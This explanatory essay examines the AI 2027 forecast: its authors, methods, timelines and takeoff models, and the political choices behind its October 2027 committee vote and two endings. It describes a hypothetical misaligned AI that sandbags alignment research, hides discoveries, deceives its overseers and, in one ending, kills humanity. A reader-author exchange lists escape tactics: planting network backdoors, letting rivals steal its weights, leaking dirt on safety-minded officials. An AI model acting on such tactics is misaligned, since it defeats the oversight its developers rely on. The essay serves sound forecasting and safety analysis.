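# Political branch points chosen by the authors of AI 2027 and similar AI scenarios

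## What a scenario forecast is and why it has to make political choices

AI 2027 is a long story, told in date order, about how artificial intelligence might develop in the second half of the 2020s. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote it, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. The story starts in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. By the autumn of 2027, AI systems do most of the research at the leading American company, and staff there find signs that the newest system is working against them. The story then splits into two endings, depending on how a committee of company and government officials votes in October 2027. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design and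 ends up with AIs that do what their makers intended.

"Our goal is predictive accuracy," write Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in *AI 2027*, and they add that the text recommends nothing. In *Footnotes* to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that some people blend prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, whereas they hope events prove them wrong. Lifland described a second aim in a podcast interview (Filan, 2026, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*). He said that plenty of people had warned of an AI takeover but few had worked through what one would look like, and that a wide audience finds a story more real than an abstract argument. The two aims can conflict, because each detail that makes a story vivid also makes it less likely to come true.

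Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until he left in 2024. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting competition. Larsen founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and so had some experience of Washington. Dean forecast computing power and security. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them readable and claims no credit for the forecast itself. More than 100 people commented on a draft.

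In AI 2027, the leading American company is OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Its Chinese counterpart is DeepCent. The authors invented both companies to avoid singling out a real one, but the United States and China appear under their own names, and Vice President Vance wins the 2028 presidential election.

### Scenario forecasts and branch points

A scenario forecast is a detailed, dated story of one possible future that its authors offer as a forecast as well as an illustration. Kokotajlo explained how this differs from fiction to the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He recalled an early workshop on writing AI futures where some participants, including him, wrote dated timelines, while others invented a character and described a day in her life in 2035. He thinks most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point,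 whereas he was trying to guess what would happen.

The usual kind of forecast gives a probability that some event will happen by some date. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*) that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, and that he sees stories as a complement to such claims. He thinks a story adds a check on coherence, because an author who has to write the steps down in order sometimes finds that a possibility they had dismissed makes sense at every step, or that one they believed in has holes they cannot fix.

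A branch point, or fork, is the moment at which a scenario divides into two or more continuations. A fork is political when people or institutions decide which continuation follows, through a leak, a vote, a law or a treaty. Many political events in AI 2027 are not forks. Early in 2027, for example, China steals the files that contain OpenBrain's best model. The theft could have failed and led to a different story, but AI 2027 includes only the version in which it succeeds.

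A fork can show how a choice might change the outcome, which a bare probability does not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models under researchers' direction, points out that a 20 percent chance of some event gives an official little idea of whether her actions would change that chance. The report recommends asking conditional questions, such as how the course of AI would differ under one diplomatic choice or another. A story with a fork gives one possible answer to one such question.

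### The technical terms

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. It lasts nine months in the race ending. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and in many copies. By December, OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

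*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measures the acceleration with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it. A multiplier of 5 means that a company's researchers make as much progress in one week as they would in five weeks without any AI newer than 2024. The paper estimates a multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, and 2,000 for superintelligence. To get dates, it first estimates how long humans alone would need for each step, then shortens that time as the multiplier rises. Humans alone would need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher (with a 15 percent chance that the step takes no time at all), but in the simulation it takes about 0.3 years. The multiplier covers only algorithms, and roughly half of past progress came from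 more computing power, so the paper estimates that a multiplier of 4 about doubles the overall pace.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast is conditional on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. On that assumption, its median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80 percent range from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. For example, developers who want a chatbot to have interesting conversations might reward it for long ones, and it might learn to stall. The misalignment in AI 2027 is worse because the AI hides it. OpenBrain trains its models to follow a written set of principles, but one model, Agent-4, has other goals, including increasing its own influence, and appears to sabotage research that could expose its misalignment.

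An exogenous event is one that somebody adds to a model or story from outside because the model's own equations do not produce it. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which presents models behind AI 2027, estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive. It assumes no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or solar flare, no serious supply chain disruption, and no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves. A law that stopped a training run and the scenario's vote of October 2027 are therefore both exogenous to these models, just as a solar flare is.

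### The most likely year and the median year

The title AI 2027 has caused some confusion about how soon its authors expected the events in the scenario. The mode of a distribution is its single most likely value, and the median is the value with half the probability on each side. The two often differ for dates of technical breakthroughs, because a breakthrough can come decades late but only a few years early. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 percent to 2026, 20 percent to 2027, 12 percent to 2028 and 10 percent to 2029, and spreads the other 48 percent over the following decades. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2029, because that is the year the running total passes 50 percent.

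On 22 November 2025, the authors added a note to AI 2027's front page "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had written much the same at launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working, but they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five futures would move more slowly.

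A reader can therefore place the date of AI 2027 on a published curve, but the scenario has no such curve for its political events. Sun pointed out to Kokotajlo that the team had detailed forecasts for computing power, timelines and takeoff but nothing comparable for politics, although much of the story depends on it.

### Why a dated story has to commit itself

A probability distribution can leave a government's reaction open. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2027 in one of his models and 2028 in the other, both of which assume that no government steps in. His "all-things-considered" median, which also allows for geopolitics and the economy, was 2030. He could add those two or three years for laws, wars and treaties that might delay the technology, along with recessions and everything else outside the models, without deciding which of them would happen.

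The writer of a dated story has to choose one outcome despite that uncertainty. Once the White House in the story learns what OpenBrain has built, the President either acts or does not, and if the writer doesn't mention a response, then in that story he does nothing. A writer can avoid some of these choices by being vague. Lifland told Filan that a vague scenario is more likely to be true, and that the team wanted the most plausible story possible at the level of detail they had chosen. That level of detail requires the writer to decide who wins each election.

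Some of these choices were nearly arbitrary. The authors first thought they would have to predict the winner of the 2024 presidential election, but dropped the question when they realised they would publish after it. For 2028 they asked people at Washington think tanks and in congressional offices, found that nobody knew, and went with a best guess. "You shouldn't read too much into it," Kokotajlo told Sun. An earlier draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, become law. The bill failed in reality, and the published version has no meaningful regulation of AI, which Kokotajlo described as reading the tea leaves. Congress and the courts don't intervene either. Kokotajlo and Lifland make this contestable forecast about American institutions in a footnote, where few readers will look for it, on the grounds that both would be too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and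 too poorly informed.

Another footnote concerns the type of contract under which OpenBrain and the government begin working together in 2026. The authors are "not at all confident" that it is the most likely arrangement and chose it to have something concrete. In 2027 the same contract, amended, becomes the legal basis of the committee that holds the deciding vote, so a detail chosen for concreteness can end up affecting much of the plot.

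Lifland explained to Filan why an author can't avoid arbitrary choices by always writing down whatever is most likely to happen next. If some extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that it doesn't happen, so the author would never include one. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in the 30 months from April 2025 to October 2027 is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 percent, which makes the uneventful story less likely than not. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises, although each additional one would have given critics an easy target.

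Prediction gets harder as the stakes for governments rise. The team also runs a tabletop exercise, a role-playing game in which people act as governments, companies or AIs. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the game begins in April 2027 of the story because that is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and major governments will consider extreme moves after it. In some games they stay passive and cede power to the leading company, in others China invades Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war. An author who reaches this point can follow one reaction, or split the story and follow two.

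### An earlier story without a fork

Before AI 2027, Kokotajlo had written a scenario forecast without branches. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 looks like*, a history of AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote what he thought would happen in 2022, took that as given, wrote 2023, and so on. He told Collier that the method of AI 2027 was very similar. He posted the 2021 story on one forum as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (kokotajlod, 2021).

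The scenario still contains political choices. Kamala Harris wins the presidency in 2024, which is mentioned only in passing in a sentence about campaign technology. The United States and China fight over chips with export controls. Governments pass patchy rules against AI propaganda. By then, the propaganda has helped split the internet into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin.

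Kokotajlo's technical predictions have held up well by most accounts, including the rise of chatbots and AI agents. Propaganda largely failed to appear on the scale he described. When Collier asked him why, he tentatively gave a political explanation. In 2021 he had expected technology companies to keep steering public debate from the left, but they mostly stopped, and some changed sides. He also made technical errors, such as expecting the new chip factories too early, and he did foresee the political decision to impose chip controls, though he dated it two years too late. But the Harris presidency and the divided internet are the kind of errors to expect when a story has to name an election winner and pick a trend.

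"What 2026 Looks Like" has no fork because Kokotajlo ended the story at 2026. He had an unfinished draft for 2027, in which the AIs take over, but he found that part difficult and confusing to write, so he published what he had. The story therefore stops before the stage at which AI 2027, which he co-wrote four years later, has a committee vote and follows both results.

That decision raises two questions. The first is what anyone can learn from a fork the authors picked by hand about the probability of the political response in it, since no model produced the vote or its result. The second is how readers understand a forecast with two endings. They may see the endings as equally likely outcomes, as a warning with a remedy attached, or as what Kokotajlo says they are, two of many possible branches.

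## The October 2027 vote in AI 2027, step by step

Both endings of AI 2027 share the same events up to the committee's vote, including the first suspicious test results and the closing arguments. The events leading to the vote begin in September 2027.

### The evidence against Agent-4

That month OpenBrain finishes Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies of it and wants it to help design its successor, Agent-5. OpenBrain intends Agent-5 to follow the company's written principles, but Agent-4 plans to make it loyal to Agent-4 instead. Kokotajlo and colleagues trace this misalignment to training, which mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Agent-4 therefore likes completing tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats everything else as an annoying constraint, as a profit-seeking chief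 executive might treat regulation.

Agent-3, the older model that tests Agent-4, finds the first sign of trouble when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment research. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been doing the work badly on purpose. Researchers' probes of activity inside the model also show copies thinking about deception and AI takeover while they work on unrelated tasks. In experiments on deliberately misaligned models, the alignment team has found that such a model would stay misaligned through training without anyone being able to tell.

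This evidence does not prove that Agent-4 is misaligned. The probes raise false alarms, and the experiments show only that OpenBrain would fail to detect a misaligned model. Sceptics inside the company also argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure data centre with Agent-3 monitoring it.

The worried researchers argue in an internal memo for shelving Agent-4 and having Agent-3 design a system that humans can understand, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind and a pause could give China the lead.

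AI 2027 has already made an important choice by this point, by having the researchers catch Agent-4. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland call it "very plausible" that nobody would, since Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman at coding and research. They are also unsure how hard the leading company would look. If nobody had caught Agent-4, there would have been no memo to leak.

### From the leak to the committee

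In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. In May, when the government required security clearances, OpenBrain had tried to prevent leaks by sidelining or firing staff who sympathised with AI safety.

The public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. The article describes the warning signs and reports test results on bioweapons, persuasion and the ability to do most white-collar jobs. OpenBrain was already unpopular, with a net approval rating of −35 percent in July, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to the anger. Soon 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. According to a footnote to the slowdown ending, this puts AI at the top of Gallup's poll for the first time. AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created some jobs, and unemployment is still within its historic range.

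Congress sends subpoenas to administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI and, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits to demand a pause. None of them can compel OpenBrain to do anything within the scenario's timeline.

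A new body, the Oversight Committee, makes the decision. White House officials fear that the AI is misaligned, that a private company has become too powerful, and that people will lose their jobs. They consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but back off when employees protest. Instead they set up the committee, with several government employees sitting alongside OpenBrain's leaders, who therefore hold some of the votes on whether to restrain their own company.

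### The arguments and the two votes

The researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. If OpenBrain keeps trusting Agent-4, they say, there is a serious chance that AIs take over.

Less worried researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. Slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government either sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. Both seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise, in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

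The committee votes 6–4 "to continue internal use of Agent-4" in the race ending and 6–4 "to slow down and reassess" in the slowdown ending. The two results differ by two members changing sides. AI 2027 does not name any of the ten members or say which two change their minds.

AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the committee members' own fears of misalignment. But the public pressure and the grounds for those fears both build before the story splits, so they are present in the race ending too. No new evidence arrives in only one branch. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending first and then wrote the hopeful branch "from roughly the same premises". Since the premises are the same up to the vote, the reader has to suppose that two committee members weighed the same facts differently in the two endings.

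Neither outcome of the vote gives the researchers what they asked for. After the race vote, OpenBrain more or less follows the chief executive's compromise. It edits the written principles and does a little retraining, which makes the warning signs go away. After the slowdown vote, Agent-4 also keeps running at first, because the faction that wants speed is still strong. But OpenBrain locks the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 had used to communicate, so they have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read.

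### Could Agent-4 have prevented the slowdown?

Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily business, and it knows the techniques for detecting misalignment, so it should realise that the researchers have caught it. One reader asked why it doesn't fight back when the company locks the shared memory.

One of the scenario's authors replied that this was a good objection, and that he had considered it before deciding to leave the story as it was. He gave several possible explanations. Agent-4 might excel at AI research but be unable to reliably get its way in corporate politics. The committee might decide out of Agent-4's sight and act before it could react. And hacking its way out while the humans were still gathering evidence would have been very risky for Agent-4. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly argue in their footnotes that a misaligned AI would probably stay in its data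 centre, because someone would eventually notice an escape, though they allow that they could be wrong.

The reader answered that doing nothing is also risky if a slowdown is at all likely, and suggested quieter moves. Agent-4 could plant a backdoor in the company's network that would let it escape even after a shutdown. It could let a competitor steal its files and blame the ordinary difficulty of defending a network. It could leak damaging information about committee members who favour safety, or give better advice to the faction that wants speed. The reader also doubted that anyone could plan and test a lock on the shared memory without the system in charge of cybersecurity finding out.

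The author agreed that these strategies were plausible but was not sure they were low-risk. He added that nothing like them had happened in the team's tabletop exercises, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He thought this was the best objection the team had received by then.

The explanation about uneven abilities is hard to reconcile with the *New York Times* article in the story, which cites tests showing "off-the-charts" powers of persuasion. In another answer, the author concedes that an Agent-4 able to steer the committee would get the vote it wanted, which leads to the race ending, so the objection may just make the slowdown ending less plausible. If so, the fork is also less political than it looks. Persuading two more committee members would not be enough for a slowdown if Agent-4 could influence what they heard or stop the company from carrying out their decision.

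Steven Veld addresses Agent-4's resistance in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later AI Futures Project scenario that differs from the slowdown ending in its treatment of Agent-4's shutdown.

### What happens after each vote

In the race ending, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with the sole goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. By November the committee is jubilant and gives Agent-5 more autonomy. China's leader, frightened by his researchers' warnings about misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. During 2028 Agent-5 and its equally misaligned Chinese counterpart talk their governments into a huge arms build-up. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1,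 will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs, though people think it will serve humanity. By mid-2030 it needs the land that people occupy, and it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, quintupling its alignment expertise. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers and contradict each other, and the team works out that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries it needs to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in plain English. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but researchers can read its reasoning and learn what went wrong. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned, and in April they reach superintelligence with Safer-4. A treaty with China follows in July, and the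 Vice President wins the election in November. Poverty disappears, although inequality rises sharply. In 2030 the Chinese Communist Party falls in a bloodless coup that the superintelligences on both sides had planned for years. Countries join a world government under obvious American control, and people begin to settle the solar system.

### The political choices after the slowdown vote

After the slowdown vote, AI 2027 has to settle several more political questions to reach that outcome, and it leaves the last one open.

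| Date | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Transfer most of the computing power of five rival American companies to OpenBrain | The President, with the rivals' cooperation |
| December 2027 | No deal between the United States and China | Both governments |
| February 2028 | "We win, they lose": race China instead of seeking a compromise | The President, after consulting advisers and the committee |
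| March 2028 | Equal access to AI for both major parties in the election | The Oversight Committee |
| July 2028 | A treaty with China | Both governments, on terms that their AIs negotiate |
| Left open | Whether the committee gives up its control over AI | The Oversight Committee |

The good outcome depends heavily on the first of these. OpenBrain loses its lead by switching to a safer design, and by December DeepCent has caught up, as opponents of a slowdown had warned. OpenBrain is slightly ahead again by February because the President transfers computing power to it under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence. But the transfer works only because the rival companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, in return for places in the new organisation. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that if the leaders had resisted, it would have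 been "a huge political and legal nightmare".

The next two decisions make a good outcome less likely. In December, China wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but they end up doing nothing because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the technology for checking compliance. In February, Safer-3, the model before Safer-4, sets out three strategies for the President: hold back and let China overtake him, race hard, or make a deal. He chooses to race, hoping that China won't go to war and that, if it does, the two sides can make a deal before the war turns nuclear. China does not attack, and everything later in the slowdown ending depends on that, though AI 2027 never presents it as a decision.

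The argument from October comes up again in April. The AIs wrote most of the tests that suggest Safer-4 is safe, and some alignment researchers beg for more time to check. If Safer-4 is misaligned, they will find out too late. This time OpenBrain carries on, because DeepCent is close behind. Humanity survives because Safer-4 turns out to be aligned. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". Kokotajlo and Lifland add that it was harder to write than the race ending, because they were trying to reach a good result from a difficult starting point.

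The July treaty prevents a war, but the race ending has a treaty that works in almost the same way, so the treaty alone does not explain why the slowdown ending is better. In the slowdown ending, China's new model, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China. Safer-4 bargains for most of the resources in space, and the two AIs agree to design a common successor, named Consensus-1 as in the race ending, and chips that can run nothing else. Unlike the negotiators in the race ending, Safer-4 is on the side of its human principals. It reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 gives Beijing a cover story. Safer-4's loyalty results from the October vote and the alignment work that the vote made possible.

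Equal access to AI in the election affects who governs people but has little to do with whether they survive. Committee members support different candidates, and under rules they adopted in November, all members can read the logs of each other's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly get campaign advice from it. The members agree to give both major parties the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might otherwise go to the press. The November rules also require the whole committee to approve any change to the AI's written principles. By then the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

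### Whether the committee gives up its power

At the end of the story, the committee controls the AIs but mostly leaves democratic politics alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this can't last, because people would eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. An appendix describes two possible outcomes. In the first, members who favour democracy might alert the press or Congress. If the committee were split, the AIs would not all serve one side, so Congress could have real influence, and control might pass to it and later to the public. In the second, ambitious members purge or buy off the rest and keep power indefinitely. Some might do so because they fear what superintelligent investigators would find in their pasts. The AI could also offer them a plan, perhaps a nonviolent one, with very little risk of failure.

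AI 2027 calls both futures plausible. It suggests that the main struggle would probably have taken place in 2028, out of public view, and that by 2030 the members would already know who had won. Its list of what the slowdown ending needs to turn out well includes luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

Rodriguez and Cox, writing in 2026 about the same team's next scenario, assume the worse result and summarise AI 2027 as ending in either human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". On that reading, both outcomes of the October vote are disasters. The appendix allows for a better outcome, but only if a small group of executives and officials gives up control of the AI, and AI 2027 does not say whether the group does.

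## What the models computed and what the authors decided

AI 2027 comes with five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that many readers had missed them, and that they turn the scenario from "cool story" into "research-backed debate contribution". None of the five is about politics. They support some of the dates around the October vote, but the authors came up with the vote while drafting the scenario. They also took ideas for the draft from about 25 tabletop exercises.

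### How the timelines model reaches a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic start from a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the coding tasks AIs can complete, measured by how long a skilled human would take. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The simpler of the two methods extends this trend to the task length a superhuman coder would have to handle. The other method also estimates the gaps between test tasks and real work.

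The result depends heavily on whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill a working year, or about 2,000 hours, takes 11 doublings, which is 44 months at four months each. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and puts its superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months later, so the forecast only works if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

In the model, AI also speeds up the research that leads to the superhuman coder. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critical essay, lists the assumed speed-ups as 1.03 to 1.3 times for the AI of early 2025 and 1.05 to 1.6 times once AIs have mastered a standard set of research engineering tasks. The speed-up then rises to a factor of 5 by the time the coder arrives.

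The team has revised this part of the work several times. Lifland's changes in May 2025 lengthened his timelines somewhat, and updates in July pushed the median back by a year and a half. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues replaced a graph in the scenario because they had generated its curve incorrectly and it did not show an actual trajectory from the model. One critic, the pseudonymous writer titotal, argued, in Sun's summary, that errors in the model had created a dangerous illusion of certainty.

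None of these revisions concerned politics, because the model, as described in its forum version, *forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, assumes "no government or self-imposed slowdown".

### How the takeoff model gets from there to superintelligence

The takeoff supplement takes the superhuman coder of March 2027 as given and divides the rest of the takeoff into three steps. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with the time humans alone would need with a fixed supply of chips, then shorten it using a multiplier that rises exponentially over the step. A simulation draws many possible values for the human-only times and produces a range of dates.

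| Step | Human-only time (median) | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15 percent chance of none | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

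A short formula comes close to the last column. If humans alone would need H years, and the multiplier rises exponentially from a to b as the work gets done, the calendar time is

H × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a).

For the second step, this gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln 10, or about 0.3 years. For the third, it gives 95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) ÷ ln 8, or about 0.16 years. The first step comes out at 0.4 years, but the 15 percent chance that it takes no time lowers the median to 0.3.

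118 years of human work thus shrink to about nine months. Nine months from March 2027 is December, when the race ending reaches superintelligence. But the simulation's median end date for the whole stretch is April 2028. The medians of the separate steps don't add up to the median of the total, because a step that goes badly can take decades while one that goes well saves only a few months.

The critical essay's title refers to Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts become the bottleneck. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept a version of this. They assume that a superhuman coder writes code about 100 times faster than the company's engineers, but they give it a multiplier of only 5 because researchers still have to wait for experiments and think about the results. They reject the stronger claim that if AI can't speed up a task that takes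 a tenth of researchers' time, the whole speed-up is capped at ten. An AI that chose much better experiments would get more progress out of each one, however long each took to run.

These numbers depend on judgement at every point. Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods to estimate the superhuman researcher's multiplier. Multiplying a list of separate speed-ups gave 417, which they said "feels too high". The other two methods gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. Those two methods relied on informal polls, the answers of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and an earlier survey of five people from leading AI companies.

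The 19 years for the second step come from a calculation that is very sensitive to one guess. It assumes that researchers need 10 years of human-only work to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to build one as good as its best. That raises total effort from 10 to 15 years, a factor of 1.5. The second step is defined as twice as large, so total effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 squared, from 15 years to almost 34, a difference of about 19. Changing the guess from 5 years to 10 raises the result from 19 years to 60.

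The team consulted professional forecasters at FutureSearch, who expected slower progress. Their combined medians were 0.55 years for the first step and one year for the second. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups stress-test influential takeoff models by challenging their core assumptions and checking how much the results move when the inputs change. Outsiders can do this with the takeoff forecast because the team published its code, but not with the committee's 6–4 vote, which has no inputs to change.

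### How the authors drafted the story

Lifland told Filan that he wrote most of the first version in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, and that Larsen joined around the middle of that year. The draft that became AI 2027 dates from December 2024, and the largest round of comments came at the end of that month.

The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, as Kokotajlo had done for his 2021 story. Then they discarded the whole draft and started again.

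The forecasts and the story had only a limited influence on each other, so even the technical dates are only partly model output. The team put Romeo Dean's early estimates of computing power straight into the scenario. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. According to Lifland, the takeoff forecast helped the team space out the milestones, but otherwise the team used the two forecasts mainly to explain what it already thought. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making its takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge in the takeoff supplement that they kept adjusting their forecasts after fixing the scenario's dates. They defend the older dates as nearly as plausible as their new medians.

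The authors wrote the race ending first, by continuing with what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they went back to the same fork and asked what would most likely lead to humans staying in control. The committee votes to slow down in this ending because the authors had already decided that humans would keep control and needed a route to that outcome.

Filan asked Lifland why the team included a second ending if they thought the race was more likely. Lifland was not sure he remembered the main reasons, but he gave several. The team wanted to see what success would look like and which decisions separated it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were, and they wanted to appeal to a wider range of readers. The last two reasons concern presentation and don't depend on how likely the team thought a slowdown was.

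For a while the team also tried to write a different slowdown ending, one that would turn out well even if solving alignment took much longer than two or three months, but they could not make it realistic. A long slowdown needs other countries, above all China, to hold back for just as long, and Lifland said it was very hard to make the geopolitical assumptions this required. This is partly why the slowdown in the published ending is short.

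### What the tabletop exercises contributed

Kokotajlo told Sun on jasmi.news that when the authors got to the stranger parts of 2027, they stopped to run several role-playing games, then went back to the draft with ideas from what the players had done. They considered turning the events of one game directly into the scenario, but decided to write their own.

His favourite example is lie detectors. In one game, somebody proposed having the AIs invent a polygraph that works on humans. This made treaties easier to trust, since each side could question the other's leaders every day about cheating. The president also used the device to test the loyalty of his own people, many of whom failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed. None of this happens in AI 2027. It mentions lie detection in a box about ways to verify a treaty, with the comment that politicians don't want the technology to spread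 because it would make it harder for them to lie. The authors had not thought of this possibility before the game, and they then judged for themselves how much it would matter.

The authors have not published how often each outcome occurred. The front page of AI 2027 gives the approximate number of exercises but not how many ended each way, and the team says only that outcomes happened in some games, in others or in a few. Readers can't tell how many of the 25 or so groups slowed down when they had the chance. Even a count would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 10 groups out of 25 had slowed down, the 95 percent range for the underlying rate would run from about 23 to 59 percent. That rate would also describe how players behave in a game, which may differ from how officials behave in office.

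### What the vote does to the numbers

No model produced the vote, but it changes several of the quantities the models deal with. In October 2027 Agent-4 has a multiplier of 70. After the slowdown vote, OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, whose multiplier only just reaches 20. In November the President's transfer of computing power raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI chips from 20 percent to 50 percent. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 in the slowdown ending and in December 2027 in the race ending.

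These numbers seem inconsistent at first. One month at a multiplier of 70 produces as much algorithmic progress as 70 months of unaided human work, while one month at 20 produces 20 months' worth. Each month OpenBrain spends with the weaker model therefore sets it back by 50 months of human work, yet the two endings are only four months apart.

This is because lost work takes less time to make up later, when research runs faster. At a multiplier of 20, OpenBrain needs two and a half months to do 50 months of human work, and at 200 it needs about a week. The length of the delay therefore depends mostly on how soon the company gets back to a high multiplier. In the story, Safer-3 reaches 200 in February 2028, only four months after the vote.

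Under the takeoff supplement's figures, the date of superintelligence depends heavily on that recovery. If Safer-1 counts as roughly a superhuman AI researcher and the multiplier then stays at 20, the 19 years of human work in the second step would take about 11 months, and the 95 years in the third would take almost five years. Superintelligence would arrive around the middle of 2033.

The slowdown ending reaches superintelligence four months later than the race ending, and most of that delay accumulates by February 2028. The race ending has a superintelligent AI researcher, for which the supplement estimates a multiplier of 250, in November 2027. In the slowdown ending, Safer-3, which is a little slower, arrives three months later. The last step to superintelligence then takes about one month in the race ending and two in the slowdown ending, which adds the fourth month. The authors wrote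 these dates into the story. The supplement's summary table compares the model's results only with the race ending.

### Which assumptions keep the delay short

OpenBrain gives up Agent-4 but keeps most of the research behind it. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the company builds Safer-1 on Agent-2's early training and uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because unassisted humans could no longer keep up. Safer-3 returns to an architecture like Agent-4's, with Safer-2 monitoring it. The alignment team also learns from what Agent-4 had discovered, and hidden, about reading AI models' internals. A more cautious committee might have refused to use any work involving a model that had been caught lying. OpenBrain would then have had to repeat months of research much more slowly.

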